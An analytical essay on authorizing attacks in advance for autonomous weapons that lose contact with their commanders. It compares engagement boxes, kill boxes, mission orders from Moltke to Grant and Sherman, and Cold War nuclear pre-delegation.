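# Authorizing Attacks in Advance for Weapons That Lose Contact With Their Commanders

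## What it means to authorize an attack in advance

Military commanders generally want to stay in contact with the weapons and units they send out so that they can redirect or recall them. They can lose contact when the enemy jams the radio, a ridge blocks the signal, the target is too far away, or the attackers keep their own transmitters off to avoid detection. Conditions that prevent messages between a weapon and its operator are called denied communications. A commander who expects them can give up the attack or set its terms before the weapon leaves. Setting the terms beforehand is a form of pre-delegation, which means granting authority to use force before the occasion arises, so that nobody has to ask again.

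For example, a commander might send a loitering munition, an expendable aircraft with a warhead that can circle an area and search before it strikes, toward enemy air defenses where radio contact will probably fail. The order authorizes one attack on an air-defense radar within a rectangle of 20 by 30 kilometers, between 02:00 and 04:00. It excludes two zones inside the rectangle, one around a town and one around a civilian airport. If the munition has found no radar by 04:00, it must destroy itself.

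The rectangle is the engagement box and the two hours are the time window. "Air-defense radars" names a target class, which is a kind of object rather than one identified object. The commander need not know where any radar is, or whether the box contains one. The munition carries a target profile, the sensor pattern it uses to recognize a member of the class. For a radar, that might be the frequency and spacing of its pulses. A decoy that sends out the right pulses can fit the profile without being an air-defense radar. The bounds of the authorization are its limits on area, time, target class and number of attacks, together with its conditions for stopping.

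Proposals for real planning are similar. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, suggests a checklist for American staffs that covers flight paths, engagement areas, how long a weapon may operate without human contact, and which targets it may attack in each phase of an operation. The monograph also cites an easy case from a 2018 US working paper, in which a weapon is confined to an enemy headquarters complex. The whole complex is a military objective, so the attack resembles shelling it with artillery. The invented order is a harder case because its box covers 600 square kilometers, most of which will be fields, roads and houses. Only the target profile and the two exclusion zones keep the warhead away from them.

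### The stages of an engagement

An engagement is an attack on a particular target, from detecting it to striking it. The former US deputy secretary of defense Robert Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, describes it as a sequence of actions, which soldiers also call a kill chain. The U.S. Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), a manual of joint targeting doctrine, gives a fuller breakdown. The department approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026, as Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, reported, so the 2018 text is no longer current. The work it lists is still a good guide to what an attack involves:

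- Detect. A sensor picks up something that might be a target.
- Identify. Further observation confirms what the object is and where it is, and sensors then follow it. If they lose it, the identification usually has to start over.
- Decide. Staff check the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the list of protected sites. They estimate the harm to civilians and choose a weapon, and someone approves the attack. This can take a long time.
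- Strike. The order goes out, and the people who carry it out must receive and understand it. Identification continues during the attack, in case something changes that would affect the decision.
- Assess. Someone examines the result. After a confirmed miss, a commander may authorize another attempt.

The crew of a single aircraft with good sensors can do nearly all of this on the spot. A remotely operated drone carries the sensor, but the people who make the judgments are on the ground. The drone can detect a target without a communications link. It needs a link to send back the picture if a person is to identify the target or decide what to do next, and to receive an order to strike or a later order to stop. Assessing the result also requires a link, unless another aircraft goes to look.

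Without the link, each step has to happen aboard the weapon or before it leaves. In the invented order, the commander decides to attack a class of objects hours before the munition detects any of them. The munition then detects, identifies and strikes on its own. Deciding early has precedent, since the 2018 doctrine recommended doing as much of the coordination and decision-making as possible in advance for targets that appear and vanish quickly.

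### What jamming, distance and radio silence each remove

A jammer overwhelms a receiver with noise, so its effect depends on which receiver it reaches. A jammer near the target mainly blocks the weapon's receiver. Commands stop arriving, including any command to break off, but the weapon's video may still reach an operator far behind the front, who can then watch the attack but not stop it. A jammer near the operator's antenna blocks the video but may leave the commands intact. Jamming of satellite navigation is a separate and serious problem for advance authorization. A weapon that cannot determine its own position also cannot determine whether it is inside its engagement box, unless it can navigate some other way.

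Distance and terrain usually cut communication in both directions at once, but planners can predict the loss. Most short-range radio needs a clear line between the antennas. Over flat ground, the limit in kilometers is roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in meters. A drone at 100 meters loses contact with a ground antenna at 10 meters when they are about 54 kilometers apart. If the drone descends to 25 meters, the limit falls to about 34 kilometers. Hills shorten the range further. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterland Operations* (2020) gives the example of a control center in a valley, which has a shorter range for this reason, and adds that radio power and antenna size also limit contact with aircraft.

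A force may choose radio silence because a transmitter gives away its position. A munition that sends nothing can still receive messages, so a commander willing to break silence could recall it without knowing where it was or what it had found. If the commander also stays silent, no messages pass between them.

The main military reason for weapons that find their own targets is that communications can fail. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes such weapons as a way to operate where communications are degraded or absent and traditional systems might not work.

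### A target, a class or a purpose

A commander can fix three quite different things beforehand, and the Air Force doctrine has examples of each.

One thing a commander can authorize in advance is an attack on a particular target. Aircraft fly scheduled missions against fixed sites, or against vehicles that planners do not expect to move before the attack, such as dug-in tanks. The main uncertainty is whether the target will still be there.

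A commander can also authorize attacks on a class of target within an area. The crew receives a place to search and a list of priorities, such as artillery first and armor second, and looks for targets itself. If the area is empty, the crew should be ready to go on to a backup target. The commander hasn't chosen the specific objects to attack, so the crew has to judge whether each one it finds belongs to the class.

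The commander can also specify only a purpose, such as delaying an enemy brigade for 72 hours, and let the subordinate decide how to achieve it, perhaps by bombing a bridge or the brigade's fuel trucks. An order that states the task and its purpose but leaves the method open is called a mission order. The commander's intent, a short statement of the purpose and the desired end state, guides the subordinate when the plan no longer fits the situation.

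The invented order authorizes attacks on a class of targets within an area. It is far narrower than a mission order, and it gives the munition no purpose to weigh against its target profile. Suppose the commander wants the radars destroyed so that bombers can pass at 03:30, but headquarters cancels the bombers at 02:45. A pilot who knew the purpose and heard the news might turn back. Even if the news could reach the munition, it would continue unless explicitly ordered to stop.

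### From a homing missile to a weapon that searches

Work traces American homing weapons to the Mk-24 "Fido", a torpedo that from May 1943 steered toward the sound of German submarines. The heat-seeking Sidewinder missile entered combat in 1958. With these weapons, a person chooses one submarine or aircraft and fires, and the weapon only has to follow that target.

With the CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the human choice is a little more general. The bomb glides to a group of armored vehicles and releases 40 small warheads, each of which uses laser and infrared sensors to find a vehicle. A person chooses the group, but not which warhead goes to which vehicle. The group must be compact, because one bomb covers an area of at most about 460 by 150 meters.

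The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, was designed to catch mobile missile launchers that fired and then hid, as Iraq's had done in 1991. It could fly out 70 miles, search 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometers) and attack anything whose signature matched its library of approved targets. The person who launched it would have chosen only a class of target and an area more than two thousand times the size of the CBU-105's, not a particular missile launcher or group of launchers.

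LOCAAS passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it. Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially as the search area or flight time grew. A data link would have let an operator confirm each target, but according to Work it would also have raised the cost and given the enemy something new to attack. The hypothetical engagement box is nearly four times as large as the area LOCAAS could search.

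### Kill boxes

Human pilots already attack under authorizations much like the invented one. A kill box is an area of ground and the airspace above it where aircraft may attack surface targets without further coordination with the commander who set it up, and without a controller clearing each weapon release. *Kill Box Update 2022* (Fillman and DeFore, 2022) traces the idea to planners in South Korea and West Germany in the late 1970s, who drew up grids to coordinate bombers, fighters, attack helicopters and artillery.

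*Kill Box Update* (Neuenswander, Bielinski and Smith, 2008) recounts that in the 1991 Gulf War each box was a square about 30 nautical miles (56 kilometers) on each side. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, planners divided each square into nine "keypads" of 10 by 10 nautical miles, or about 340 square kilometers. The invented box would cover almost two keypads. Aircraft hunted for targets only in an "open" box, where ground forces kept their artillery fire below an agreed altitude. A 2005 manual introduced blue and purple boxes. Aircraft may attack ground targets in a blue box without further coordination. A purple box also allows artillery fire, with altitude limits to keep the shells and the aircraft apart.

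A kill box lets crews attack quickly because, as Fillman and DeFore describe it, the forces have completed the coordination beforehand. The pilot still has to identify the target and can still hold fire. The U.S. Air Force states explicitly that opening a box does not permit indiscriminate fire into it, and that the rules of engagement and the law of war continue to apply.

A box also protects friendly troops only if everyone involved knows where it is and whether it is open. For years, American planning software used a 2004 message format that had no code for the new kind of kill box, so staffs could not carry out many instructions in the 2014 and 2018 manuals on their digital systems. Doctrine writers recognized the problem only in 2020. Tests in 2021 produced a workable format, but staffs still had to track by hand which boxes were open. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *Multi-Service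 Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Kill Box Planning and Employment* followed in 2022. Unlike a pilot, a munition under jamming cannot be told by radio that a box has closed.

### Three categories of weapon and two standards

American policy classifies weapons by who selects the target, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself while an operator monitors it and can halt it. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The invented munition is autonomous in this sense. Operators need a working link to supervise a weapon, so when jamming cuts the link, an operator-supervised weapon must either stop or continue as a fully autonomous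 one.

Some attacks are hard to classify under these definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the hypothetical case of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a particular tank formation, which a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. That looks like a specific target group, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If it does, the operator's original selection has very little effect on which tanks it attacks. How operators use a weapon in practice also matters. The American company Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly complete a whole attack sequence alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision.

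There are also two rival standards for how much people must contribute. The US policy standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", concerns people's decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require manual control of it. Many states and campaigners prefer "meaningful human control". The content of that standard is in dispute, but Deveraux takes it to mean human involvement throughout the kill chain.

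Deveraux argues that a human is always in control of such weapons, because people design them, give them missions and set their restrictions. This is true of the invented munition too, but the argument does not address how much of what the commander knew at midnight is still true at 03:40.

Any advance authorization, whether its recipient is a submarine captain, a sea mine or a drone, therefore raises the same four questions. The invented order gives these answers:

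- Which limits did the commander set? Area, time, target class, number of attacks and self-destruction. No limit concerns people who happen to be near a radar outside the two exclusion zones.
- Who or what enforces them? Navigation software enforces the box, a clock the time window, and recognition software the target class. No person does so after launch.
- What can change after the decision? The radar's crew can park it beside a hospital, friendly troops can capture it, or the two sides can agree to a ceasefire.
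- Who can stop the attack? The commander can until the link fails. After that nobody can, and a ceasefire at 02:30 would leave the munition searching until it found a radar or the clock reached 04:00.

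## Mission orders: how commanders delegate judgment to people out of contact

Long before anyone built a weapon that searched for targets, armies had to give orders to people they could not reach. Their usual solution was the mission order. The U.S. Army's doctrine manual *Mission Command* (2019) traces its modern form to Prussia. After Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, reformers such as Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau looked for better ways to command large armies over wide battlefields. They realized that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff, and could react sooner if they had the authority to decide.

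Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, turned this into a working method. He believed that no plan was reliable beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so he wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders and leave tactical details to subordinates. He argued that a general who kept intervening took over other people's work and soon had more than he could do. The German army put the method, called *Auftragstaktik* (literally "mission tactics"), into its regulations in 1888.

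American officers had a similar rule in their field regulations by 1905. When an order would take a long time to arrive and the situation might change in the meantime, they were to avoid detailed instructions, stress the objective, and let the recipient choose the means. Today the U.S. Army calls its version of this approach mission command.

### Freedom within a plan

Small Wars Journal's *Empowering a Mission Command Climate* quotes the military writer Donald Vandergriff, who denies that *Auftragstaktik* was a "ticket to a free for all", although people sometimes take it to mean that German officers could do as they pleased. The German invasion of France in May 1940 is good evidence for his view, even though it is often held up as the model of unfettered initiative.

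Germany's 1940 invasion of France began with a huge column of vehicles moving through the Ardennes forest on a strict timetable. Some commanders disliked their assigned routes and did not enforce march discipline, which threatened to delay everyone behind them. On the second morning General von Kleist, who commanded the armored group, blamed the trouble on independent decisions by junior leaders and threatened the death penalty if it got worse. Once the tanks reached the Meuse River and met the French, the same officers were expected to use their initiative constantly. Their freedom still had limits, and when General Guderian offered to resign in an argument over a short pause after the crossing, Kleist accepted.

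The U.S. Army likewise expects commanders to vary how much they delegate. A helicopter assault needs precise timing while the troops fly in and land, but a looser plan once they are on the ground. A pursuit leaves much more room for initiative than a river crossing. Practice may be less flexible. In remarks that Joint Base Langley-Eustis published before the 2019 manual came out, General Townsend admitted that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere", and that for some it differed a lot from what actually happened.

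### What a mission order contains

American orders have five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. A mission order uses the same format, but the commander gives each unit its task and the reason for it, and specifies only the coordination the units need to avoid getting in each other's way.

The commander's intent is the part that matters most when contact fails. It usually has three elements:

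- The purpose is the broader reason for the operation.
- The key tasks are things the whole force must achieve, such as holding certain terrain or having a certain effect on the enemy. They are not assignments for any one unit.
- The end state is the set of conditions that should exist when the operation is over.

In the order to delay an enemy brigade for 72 hours, the purpose might be to keep the brigade away from a port until reinforcements land there. The key task might be to deny it the two roads to the coast, and the end state might be a port in friendly hands with the defending unit still able to fight. If the brigade turned inland on the first night, an officer who knew only the task might go on blowing up bridges, while one who knew the purpose would see that this was no longer necessary and might want the bridges intact for a counterattack.

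Commanders should write the intent themselves, keep it to a short paragraph and deliver it in person if they can, so that subordinates can ask questions. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it.

The U.S. Army recommends giving such orders only under certain conditions. Subordinates must be competent, which commanders judge from training and past performance. Commanders and subordinates must trust each other, since people are reluctant to use their initiative if they expect blame for an honest mistake. They must also share an understanding of the situation and the purpose. According to the manual, this understanding fades unless they keep talking.

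The last condition is disciplined initiative. Subordinates follow the plan until they realize it no longer suits the situation, and then act to achieve the commander's intent. Before departing from the plan, they should ask whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination with the rest of the operation, and whether the action serves the higher commander's purpose. If there is time, they report first. If they cannot reach the commander and their orders no longer fit, they have a duty to act without permission.

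### Grant's letter to Sherman

The U.S. Army's example of a good mission order is a letter from the American Civil War. Ulysses S. Grant, who commanded all the Union armies, wrote it on April 4, 1864, to William T. Sherman, who commanded those in the West. *The Memoirs of General Ulysses S. Grant* reprints the full text.

Grant specified quite a lot in the letter. Sherman was to move against Joseph E. Johnston's Confederate army, break it up, then push as far as he could into the enemy's country and damage its resources for war. He was to be ready by April 25 if possible, but could not start until Grant gave the word, because Grant wanted several armies to attack at once. Grant also described what the other armies would be doing. Sherman did not strictly need this information to carry out his task, but he needed it to understand the task's purpose.

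Grant left the plan of campaign to Sherman, offering "simply to lay down the work it is desirable to have done", and asked to see the plan as early as possible. In his reply of April 10, which *Memoirs of General Sherman* prints alongside Grant's letters, Sherman assigned about 12,000 men to General Schofield, 45,000 to General Thomas and 30,000 to General McPherson, with a route for each. He also restated in his own words that the purpose was to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant. In a second letter, Grant told Sherman to follow Johnston's army as hard as possible if it showed signs of leaving to join Robert E. Lee in Virginia.

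Sherman soon had to change the plan. McPherson's army was missing four divisions, so Sherman kept it closer to the others instead of sending it on a wide march far from support. On May 9 McPherson came within a mile and a half of the railroad behind Johnston, which Sherman was counting on him to seize. But McPherson judged the town of Resaca too strong for a surprise attack and fell back three miles. Sherman had expected to chase a broken army and did not learn until that night that McPherson had fallen back.

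Slow communication explains much of this delegation, though perhaps not all of it. Telegrams between Grant and Sherman in *305 Series I Volume XXXII-III Serial 59*, a page from the war's official records, show that the letter of April 4 reached Nashville late on April 9. Sherman's telegram acknowledging it arrived the next day, about 14 hours after it left. The two generals could therefore settle plans by wire, and Grant also sent a staff officer to spend a day with Sherman and fill the gaps in the letters. But the telegraph could not have let Grant take part in McPherson's decision at Resaca. Sherman recalled that the army "stood detached from all friends" when it lost its railroad and telegraph links on November 12, just before the march to the sea.

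In a letter of April 5, 1865, in the last days of the war, Grant told Sherman to push on against the remaining Confederate armies. He left the direction of the march to Sherman, explaining that Sherman would be better able to judge it by the time the letter arrived.

Even though the two generals trusted each other, this delegation left some doubt about the goal. Sherman wrote afterward that his objective was Johnston's army, not Atlanta, while Grant remembered both as objectives. The letter does not give Sherman any city as an objective.

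### The argument from precedent

Reim opens *How AI-Powered Smart Helmets Might Change Drone Warfare* with Grant's letter to explain why the U.S. Army wants drones that operate autonomously under a commander's intent. The same reasoning could easily be used to argue for autonomous weapons.

One argument for authorizing these attacks in advance is that commanders have never approved each killing. Grant did not choose whom Sherman's soldiers shot at, and during the Cold War American presidents gave some commanders advance authority to use even nuclear weapons. Armies accept this because the commander sets limits and remains responsible for what happens within them. A munition with an engagement box and a time window has much tighter limits than Sherman had. By this reasoning, if Grant could properly authorize months of violence across Georgia, a commander can surely authorize one attack on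 one radar within two hours.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that "meaningful human control" is the wrong standard because it assumes close supervision, which armies do not rely on even for people. They would replace it with meaningful human command, in which a machine acts on its own within the bounds of a commander's intent. They also see no gap in responsibility, since a chain of human decisions always leads up to the use of the machine.

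The argument is right that delegating lethal decisions in advance is old, but it is much weaker on why armies accept it. They accept it partly because the delegation has limits and a commander is responsible for it, and partly because the person who receives the order keeps judging the situation after the commander has stopped. That is why the U.S. Army requires competence and shared understanding before commanders delegate at all.

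The railroad at Resaca was still there and still the right target, but McPherson, who could see the town, thought attacking it that day would be a mistake and retreated. The invented munition cannot make that kind of judgment. If the commander cancels the bomber mission that required destroying the radar, the radar still fits the target profile, so the munition would attack it anyway.

Surrender shows the difference more clearly. In October 1918 Corporal Alvin York was in an American patrol that slipped behind the German machine guns holding up an attack in the Argonne Forest. In the U.S. Army's account, York had killed 19 Germans and was shooting down a bayonet charge when a captured battalion commander offered to make the rest give up if York stopped firing. York accepted, and came out of the forest with 132 prisoners. The place, the time and the machine guns were all still within the patrol's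 bounds when the German officer made his offer. Nothing in those bounds would have stopped a weapon whose target class was machine-gun positions from continuing to attack.

A soldier can also refuse an unlawful order, while a munition carries out its order even if the attack has become unlawful since launch. A strike on a radar might be lawful at midnight but unlawful at 03:00 because the radar's crew has parked beside a hospital. Engineers can build in some refusals. The Cove, an Australian Army forum, describes a 2018 proposal for "minimally-just autonomy", under which weapons would learn to recognize protected objects and signals of surrender and hold their fire. That would help in the cases the designers thought of. Soldiers can also refuse for reasons nobody listed beforehand, although they do not always refuse when they should.

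In American doctrine a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility, and subordinates are accountable to the commander for how they use that authority. Hepworth and colleagues are right that the commander remains responsible when the subordinate is a machine, but a machine cannot be held accountable as a human subordinate can. Kleist could threaten officers with punishment, and Sherman could ask McPherson to explain the retreat. After a bad strike by the munition, the commander must answer for it without having seen the target.

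Human discretion also has drawbacks. When high winds scattered American paratroopers across Sicily in July 1943, small groups attacked whatever looked German or Italian wherever they landed. The U.S. Army presents this as a triumph of initiative, and it did confuse the defenders. But nobody would want a munition to do the same after the wind had carried it out of its engagement box. Some officers in the Ardennes decided that their assigned routes were too restrictive, but a weapon that works properly will follow its route.

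### Can a machine carry out a commander's intent?

If a machine could understand and apply a commander's intent, much of the contrast with McPherson would disappear. Some American generals are asking for such machines. Defense One's *The Army wants drones that understand ‘commander’s intent’* (2025) quotes Brigadier General Travis McIntosh, who said autonomy becomes useful when soldiers can fly drones "by command, not by pilot". A drone ambush currently takes four soldiers, one of them just to fly. At the same event, Major General Clair Gill described a less ambitious technology. Soldiers can instruct a drone through a large language model, which is a convenient way to issue a detailed order, but they are basically programming the drone, and the algorithms then carry out the program.

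Matthew Corbett, an Army intelligence officer writing for the Modern War Institute in 2025, described how a commander's intent might guide a jammed drone. Before launch, soldiers load the key tasks, a ranked list of enemy systems and the areas where those systems are likely to be. When jamming cuts the link, the drone visits each area in turn and compares its camera images with the list. If it finds a match, it estimates the coordinates, then flies back toward its operator until it regains contact and can report. The drone never fires in this scenario. Corbett chose key tasks because they are the easiest part of the intent to turn into machine instructions, and he recommended making them specific and close-ended. He wrote that the necessary techniques existed but that no single military system combined them.

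A 2020 assessment by Robert Bunker for the Association of the United States Army found that machines could accept risk but could not take part in mutual trust. It gave a mixed verdict on shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues keep the "no" on mutual trust but change all four mixed verdicts to "yes", though they qualify the understanding as "functional confidence" and the initiative as bounded.

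The evidence is a fictional story about a robot vehicle evacuating a wounded soldier. The commander tells it to put concealment ahead of speed, and to send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends its recommendation, detects that the message has not arrived, and takes the detour anyway, because the purpose is to save the soldier. The commander approves after learning of the detour.

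A good human driver would probably do the same. But the story assumes the ability in question, because its authors wrote the vehicle's decisions. They also acknowledge that researchers have not yet defined or measured a machine's side of shared understanding. The example also transfers badly to weapons. The vehicle shows initiative by going past a limit when the link fails. The invented munition would do the equivalent if it attacked a radar at 04:10, or just outside the rectangle, because the bombers still needed a clear path.

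The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* holds that AI systems cannot yet accurately interpret intent or assess the moral weight of consequences, and concludes that people must keep the ability to redirect or stop them. Jamming removes that ability. *Synthesized Command & Control* proposes building the commander's intent and the operational constraints into the system, so that control does not depend on occasional human intervention. That might survive the loss of a link, if someone can first show that the machine interprets the intent correctly in situations its designers did not foresee. Showing this would take a trial rather than a made-up evacuation. Testers would have to put a machine in situations where following its orders would defeat their purpose, and count how often it recognizes this.

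### Tight bounds in place of understanding

A simpler defense of the munition does not depend on the comparison with Sherman. On this view, a weapon needs no understanding if its bounds are tight enough, because the commander has already made the necessary judgments. No judgment is left to make if everything in the box that fits the target profile will remain a lawful target for the whole time window, and the commander will want it destroyed whatever else happens. An attack on an enemy headquarters complex within the next ten minutes comes close to meeting these conditions.

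I think this is the better of the two arguments, but it only works while the commander's assumptions hold, and a small box doesn't guarantee that they will. The invented commander could have shrunk the rectangle to a single hilltop, and the cancellation of the bombers at 02:45 would still have made the attack pointless. Whether the assumptions hold depends more on how quickly the situation can change compared with the length of the time window. At Resaca, the prospects changed between a note McPherson wrote at two in the afternoon and another that reached Sherman the same night.

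An engagement box is therefore much closer to a detailed order than to a mission order. It leaves open only which radar the munition attacks, and the munition selects that by matching signals, without reference to the attack's purpose. The box's limits of area and time are part of the munition's whole order. A pilot in a kill box works under similar limits, but they are only the coordinating instructions in a larger order with a purpose, and the pilot can still hold fire.

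The 1905 regulation warned American officers against giving detailed orders when messages are slow and the situation may change. Commanders who will lose contact with people should explain the purpose of their orders and allow more discretion. But the longer a munition that cannot use discretion will be out of contact, the smaller its authorized attack area should be and the sooner its authorization should expire.

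## Nuclear release authority delegated in advance during the Cold War

By the mid-1950s, American planners had to assume that a war might begin with a surprise nuclear attack on Washington that killed the president or left him unable to communicate with anyone. If only the president could release nuclear weapons, the surviving forces might never respond. But giving local commanders that authority meant that one of them might start a nuclear war because of a false report, a misjudgment or a private decision.

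### The always/never dilemma

The political scientist Peter Feaver named this conflict the always/never dilemma. In War on the Rocks' summary, the weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it, and never otherwise. Feaver (2017) explained why governments care about both requirements in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, a statement to the US Senate. An enemy who believed that a clever first strike would leave American weapons unusable would have a strong reason to strike early in a crisis. But a single accidental or unauthorized explosion could set off an exchange that threatened civilization.

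Measures that help with one half of the problem often make the other half worse. Pre-delegation makes an attack on the leadership less useful to the enemy, but it lets more people make the decision, any of whom might disobey or get confused in a battle. Strict central control reduces that risk, but it can prevent the weapons from being used even when someone has properly ordered their use. Feaver thinks the best balance depends on technology and on the enemy.

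Feaver also divides nuclear control into hardware (devices), software (rules) and "wetware" (people). Past reviews of the American system found problems with the rules and the people more often than with the devices. Feaver calls one of these problems the paradox of control. When restrictions are so tight that subordinates cannot do their jobs, they invent work-arounds that their superiors may not know about.

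### Eisenhower's instructions

The National Security Council's 1956 paper *Basic National Security Policy* left it to the president to decide whether to authorize any nuclear use in advance. President Eisenhower approved the first such authorization on April 18 of that year. It let air defense forces fire nuclear weapons at attacking aircraft over the United States and its coastal approaches, where there would be very little time to request permission.

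On May 22, 1957, Eisenhower approved a much broader authorization. It also covered attacks from the sea, attacks by Soviet or Chinese forces on American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States. It could not take effect until the Defense Department wrote detailed instructions, the State Department agreed to them and the president approved them. An earlier draft, *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (1957), would have required commanders to limit the size and number of weapons and the military targets to what was necessary, and to report any use to the president immediately.

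The drafting took about two years. The State and Defense departments disagreed over whether agreements with host countries should limit the authority to defend American forces abroad, and Eisenhower decided in June 1958 that they should. Defining an attack in advance was also hard. In *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, Lay reviewed the August 1958 draft for the White House and questioned several of its provisions. The draft defined an attack as a major assault that put the country or its major forces in immediate danger, but gave as an example a single submerged submarine trying to enter a major American port. It let commanders assume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft taking part in an attack was Soviet or Chinese, and Lay asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country instead. It also allowed strikes on attacking forces inside Soviet territory, and Lay pointed out that with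 long-range weapons, this kind of defense could amount to retaliation.

Engineers who write a target profile face the same difficulties, since some of the things that match will be the wrong things.

The 1957 authorization allowed delegation down to the commanders of numbered armies, fleets and air forces. In June 1958, Eisenhower remarked that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", but accepted that the need for speed might require greater delegation (Burr, 2001, *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*). According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that obtained many of these documents, Eisenhower worried in December 1958 about authority passing to commanders such as the head of the Seventh Army in Europe without specific presidential approval.

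The instructions of 1959 and 1960 covered the heads of the largest American commands, including Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command. They ruled out a nuclear response to minor incidents. An attack on American forces abroad could be met with nuclear weapons only if it was against "major" forces and evidently intended to make them militarily ineffective, according to the National Security Archive's summary (2001). The enemy did not have to use nuclear weapons first. If Soviet-led forces had overrun American troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, and the president had been out of reach, the American commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons.

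The version for Strategic Air Command, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, presents the authority as an emergency measure in case an attack disrupted communications. Commanders had to make sure that nobody assumed it "through accident or misinformation". The authority lasted only until they could communicate with the president or a successor.

The version for the Atlantic commander set stricter requirements for communication. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required the commander to identify every possible means of communication beforehand and be ready to use them. The commander could assume that an attack on the United States had occurred only after establishing that communications were impossible. This prevented anyone from acting just because one telephone line had failed. It also made loss of contact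 part of the evidence for war, although technical failures can cut off a headquarters too.

The same document required the commander to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before they reached their targets. Restoring communications could therefore still stop some of the retaliation, though not ballistic missiles, which could not be recalled after launch.

### Four situations and two duties to call

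President Johnson approved updated instructions on March 26, 1964, on the understanding that they were basically the same as Eisenhower's. That September the national security adviser, Bundy (1964), in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, summarized them for Johnson as four situations:

| Situation | Effort to reach the president | What the commander could attack |
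|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States through air or space | None, if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the United States from the sea | None, if the delay would let the attack through | Military targets in the air or at sea |
| Nuclear attack on the United States that has already happened | Every effort | The Soviet Union |
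| Major assault on major American forces at sea or abroad | Every effort consistent with preserving the command | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself |

The duty to call was weakest where a nuclear explosion would do the least damage to civilians. Bundy attributed this to Eisenhower's belief that using the weapons was much less serious when they would hit only military forces. The ban on striking the Soviet Union in the fourth situation was meant instead to keep a battle over, say, Berlin from automatically becoming an all-out nuclear war.

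Very few people knew about these instructions. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles feared that if they leaked, allies would restrict American nuclear weapons or even expel American forces, and Eisenhower planned to show them to only six or seven top commanders. When the Republican candidate Barry Goldwater talked about delegation during the 1964 election campaign, Johnson replied in a speech that the president alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy thought this was inaccurate and advised Johnson to acknowledge that instructions existed for special contingencies, but Johnson never corrected the record.

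The secrecy also kept out people who might have found mistakes. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, notes that even analysts writing top secret studies of how vulnerable command systems were could not freely discuss the instructions. By 1968, the standing orders, code-named Furtherance, called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, although Bundy's summary had mentioned only the Soviet Union. The orders applied no matter which country had attacked, even if the attack was conventional or accidental.

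Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing the existing orders on October 14, 1968, and Johnson agreed the next day. Under the new orders, commanders could make a limited response against the country responsible, and would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. Walt Rostow, then the national security adviser, called the old arrangement "dangerous."

By then the Soviet Union and China had been open rivals for years, so a living president would probably have asked which of them had attacked. American war planners had already given the president a way to withhold strikes on particular countries, but apparently nobody had added a matching exception to the orders that would apply if there were no president. Eisenhower had guarded the wording of those orders carefully, but it did not allow for a change in world politics. Burr could not find out why the correction took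 so long.

### Locks, and who holds the code

In these years most of the limits existed only on paper. *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, a 1977 newspaper report, covers former Pentagon adviser Daniel Ellsberg's account of a visit to Kunsan in South Korea. Ellsberg said that in 1960 a major there had 12 aircraft, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb, and believed he could order them to attack. This secondhand account of the major's belief does not show that he had this authority, but it suggests how far practice at a remote base could drift from instructions that only a handful of commanders had read.

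American inspectors found similar problems in Europe, where allied pilots sat in aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs. In one story, whose details are unclear, the only sign of American control at a German airfield was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry planned to shoot the pilot if he tried to take off without permission, but an inspector told him to shoot the bomb instead.

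The technical solution was the permissive action link, a coded lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right numbers. On June 6, 1962, President Kennedy decided to buy these locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would deliver them. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) contains the decision and an analysis by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner.

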